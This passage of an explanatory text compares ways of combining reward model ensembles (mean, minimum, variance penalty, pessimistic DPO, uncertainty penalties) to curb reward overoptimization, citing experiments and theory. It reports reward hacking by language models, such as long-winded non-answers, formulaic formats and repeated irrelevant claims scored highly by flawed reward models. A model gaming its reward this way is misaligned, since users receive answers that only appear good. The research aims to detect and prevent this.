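Caution also does little harm in this example. Suppose each reward model wrongly scores 1% of the good answers as 0. Taking the minimum then rules out about 5% of the good answers, but the rest are just as good. By contrast, the applicant who gave up on the loan because of model E had no other loan to take.

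The minimum does worse than the average when the errors are ordinary noise. If the five scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, their average contains all the information they hold about the true reward. The minimum has a variance of about $0.45\sigma^2$, compared with $0.2\sigma^2$ for the average. Its downward bias, calculated earlier, does no harm here because it is the same for every answer. So the better rule depends on whether reward models make a few large mistakes or many small ones.

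### Five reward models and a simulated judge

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining scores. They used a method from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a much larger "gold" reward model plays the part of the human judges. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts.
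2. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, picked the better answer. In one version the researchers then reversed 25% of these labels, because human judges often disagree about that much.
3. Five small reward models learned from the labels. They had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.
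4. The researchers optimized answers against the combined score and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

With $R_i$ the score from reward model $i$ and $k$ the number of models, the three combined scores were

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i)$$

The last is the approximation to entropic risk described earlier, applied to rewards instead of losses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes the link explicit by deriving a replacement for the reward from distributionally robust optimization with a KL penalty.

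In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the true reward by about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. The true reward never fell as $n$ grew with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it fell with the mean when the labels were noisy.

The choice of rule mattered more in some tests than in others. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues also measured how often each method's answer beat the answer from a single reward model, where 50% means no improvement.

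| Test | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500, reward models with 44 million parameters | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward models with 7 million parameters | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |

In the first row, the differences are no larger than the variation between the single models. In the second row, the mean did no better than one reward model, while the minimum and the variance penalty both helped. The difference between the minimum and the variance penalty is again too small to matter.

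Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a KL penalty of 0.01, both methods eliminated it with no notable loss of true reward. With a single reward model, this took a KL penalty of 0.2, which kept the language model so close to its starting point that performance suffered. The cautious rules therefore made training less conservative overall in this experiment, because they allowed a KL penalty one-twentieth as large.

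The researchers also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This fits the idea that training on the mean moves the language model towards answers that some reward models score too highly. Overoptimized answers can be easy to recognize. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one language model trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeatedly said it was a hub for a variety of airlines.

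### Scores without a common zero

Reward model training does not determine the baseline score for a prompt, because only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the predicted preferences. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves those preferences unchanged, so two equally good reward models can have quite different baselines on the same prompt.

Adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores doesn't change which answer the mean favours, but it can change which answer the minimum favours. Suppose four reward models give answer X a score of 1 and answer Y a score of 0, while a fifth gives X 0.25 and Y 0.75. Both the mean and the minimum favour X. If both of the fifth model's scores are lowered by 5, the mean still favours X by the same margin, but the fifth model now gives the lowest score to both answers, so the minimum depends on it alone and favours Y. This is the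 baseline problem from the example with two quadratic losses, and it can make the ensemble's decisions depend on a single model that happens to have a low baseline. The variance penalty is also affected, because it counts differences in baseline as disagreement.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) say that taking the minimum or median of several reward models' scores is meaningless without a correction. They add a small term to each model's training objective, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, where $r$ is the model's score and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$. The term pulls the average of the two scores towards zero.

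Coste and colleagues describe no such step. Taking the minimum across their ensemble still beat using a single reward model, which would have been very unlikely if one member's baseline had been lowest on most prompts. The five members came from the same pretrained network and data, which may have kept their baselines close.

A common alternative is to rescale each model's scores to have the same average and spread over a whole dataset. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this over the behaviour of a reference policy before measuring worst-case rewards. This rescaling may not be enough for an ensemble minimum. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a judge can have the right average overall and still be too harsh or too generous on particular prompts.

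### Mistakes that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found that an ensemble's value depends on how its members were trained. They studied three tasks: summarizing posts, answering helpfully, and writing summaries faithful to the source. For each task and each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on the first two tasks. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

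Ensembles of five reward models beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues used only the second kind. The first kind takes a lot of compute because every member has to be pretrained from scratch.

The minimum did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment than in the earlier one. Overall, it was inferior to the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation. Baselines can't be the reason, since Eisenstein and colleagues had fixed them. Their data came from human judges, whereas Coste and colleagues simulated both the judge and the noise, so the mistakes may have been of a different kind. Neither experiment shows which rule is better in general.

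More seriously, no rule worked when every member made the same mistake, because even the minimum of five scores is too high when all five are too high. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote ones that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and helpful assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, all the reward models gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

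### When an ensemble helps

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain these results. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$. If training works perfectly, the new probability of answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

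where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. An error of size $\varepsilon$ in the reward therefore multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}$. If a reward model overrates an answer by 1, the factor is 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$. If only one of five models makes the mistake, the error in the mean is 0.2, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor falls to 7.4. If all five make it, the factor is still 22,000.

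They then ask what happens as an ensemble grows, assuming that its members are independent draws from the same training process and that the ensemble averages their scores. The true reward of the resulting language model approaches what it would have been if the model had trained on the *expected* score of that process, and the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members. If the members' errors average to zero on every answer, the expected score is the true reward, and a large enough ensemble is as good as perfect human judgement. If the process has a bias, a larger ensemble reproduces the bias more exactly. Their experiments did not include ensembles, so only the proof supports this result.

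The theorem applies to the mean but not to the minimum, because the minimum's downward bias, calculated earlier, grows with the size of the ensemble and is largest for answers the members disagree on.

Afrin and Shihab describe partial overlap between errors. If each of $J$ members has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean has the same variance as the mean of

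$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than 2.

If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and $v$ is the variance of the ensemble mean's error (or a suitable upper bound on it), then the mean overstates the quality of the highest-scoring of $K$ answers by at most $\sqrt{2v \ln K}$ in expectation. This excludes any error shared by all answers to the prompt, which can't affect the choice between them. For five members with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound is $1.1\sigma$ at 16 answers and $1.9\sigma$ at 12,500. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is already $1.8\sigma$ at 16 answers, so the correlation raises the bound almost as much as searching nearly 800 times as many answers. The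 bound assumes that the errors' tails and variance don't get worse during the search, which is a strong condition for reinforcement learning, where the answers drift away from the training data.

Their most important result for the worst-case rule is that scores alone can't reveal an error that all members share. Suppose all five members give an answer a score of 3. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all give 3, whether the true reward is 3 or every member is 2 points too high and the true reward is 1. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between members, which averaging already reduces. Detecting the shared part requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human check or a program that verifies the answer.

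Outside measures of an ensemble's quality also contain errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to measure true quality, but it had trained on the same data as the ensemble, so they added a second judge that had not. A judge that shares the members' mistakes makes an ensemble look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab prove that a judge with independent random errors makes it look worse, because the judge's noise can't be distinguished from an error that every member shares.

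### Answers that every language model finds likely

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model, by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. DPO can also overoptimize. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that the quality of answers improved over the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly.

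PEPO splits the data into parts, trains one language model on each, and gives every answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose one model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The minimums are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which become 25%, 50% and 25% after rescaling. The second answer is now the most likely, although neither model ranks it first. Both models give it 0.2, while each of the other answers gets only 0.1 from one of them.

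On a standard set of 805 prompts, a separate language model compared each method's answers with those of the starting model. With a Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of the time, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. With a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each figure comes from the best pass through the data in a single training run. Barla and colleagues did not compare the minimum with a plain average of the same models, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the worst-case rule.

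The exact minimum was too cautious to use on a large scale. To sample from it, a program draws an answer from one of the models and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that answer, divided by the probability the drawing model gives it. In the example with three answers, the program accepts 40% of draws. As training continued, the real models agreed less and less, so the acceptance rate fell towards zero. One evaluation took about 80 hours. This is the same failure as an empty overlap between loan models. The researchers suggest that a system could respond by admitting that it doesn't know the answer.

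They used two substitutes. The first takes the minimum separately for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at one step. Like the other stepwise minimums discussed earlier, it is even more pessimistic in theory, but it never rejects an answer, and it produced the win rates above. The second scores whole answers by the mean probability minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Their proof covers a multiple of $\sqrt{L-1}$ for $L$ models, which makes the score at most as high as the minimum. In practice a multiple of 0.1 worked better and accepted about 80% of draws. This much milder rule had the highest win rate after one pass with the Llama model, and the stepwise minimum came close in far less time.

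The exact version of PEPO gives the models' rewards a common baseline by subtracting each model's average implied reward for the prompt. The token version skips this step, but each model's probabilities add up to one at every token, which also limits how far the baselines can differ. Larger ensembles weren't always better, because they left each model too little data to learn from. Three models worked well for Llama and two for the others.

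### Penalties for unfamiliar and disputed answers

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a way to look for such answers without an ensemble. The method trains a small second network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. If the prediction for an answer is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. It first rescales both the scores and the penalties to mean zero and variance one.

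They tested this on three sets of reasoning problems with up to 512 answers per problem. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Problems | Reward model alone, best at any number of answers | Reward model alone, 512 answers | Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | **81.1%** | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | **11.9%** |
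| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | **22.1%** |

Caution did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. On the two harder sets, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar answer. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from catching answers in the wrong format, since one of the wrong answers it caught had also ignored the required format. The experiment has no ensemble, so it doesn't compare the minimum with the mean, but it does bear on how much caution to use. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of answers close to the starting model's, because it also blocks good answers that are slightly unusual.

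In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) use an ensemble of ten reward models. They train the language model on the mean score but multiply the KL penalty by the variance between the ten scores. The language model can then change freely on answers where the reward models agree, but has to stay near its starting point where they disagree.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the variance rule and 80 times with the mean and an ordinary KL penalty. The average true reward was 0.34 with the variance rule and 0.31 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 5% of runs with the variance rule ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% without it. They did not test taking the minimum across the reward models.

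They saw the same pattern with two larger language models, using a range of possible scores from other AI systems instead of an ensemble. The risk fell in all six combinations, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in one of the weakest. These tests favour the method, because the researchers drew each noisy score from the range and defined the true reward as its midpoint. The errors therefore averaged to zero, which isn't guaranteed with real reward models.

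### Caution at one stage and hacking at the next

All these experiments measure the result of a single stage of training, but developers often train in several stages, and caution in an early one may cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models trained conservatively on a fixed dataset and then with reinforcement learning against an ensemble. It reports that more conservative early training led to more reward hacking later, and that the damage grew roughly as a power of the setting that controls the conservatism. The best setting therefore balances quality after the first stage against hacking in the second.

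The second stage in that study maximizes the ensemble's mean reward, and the language model quickly finds answers that some members overrate but others do not. Taking the minimum can give such answers a low score, so a cautious rule in the second stage might reduce the damage.
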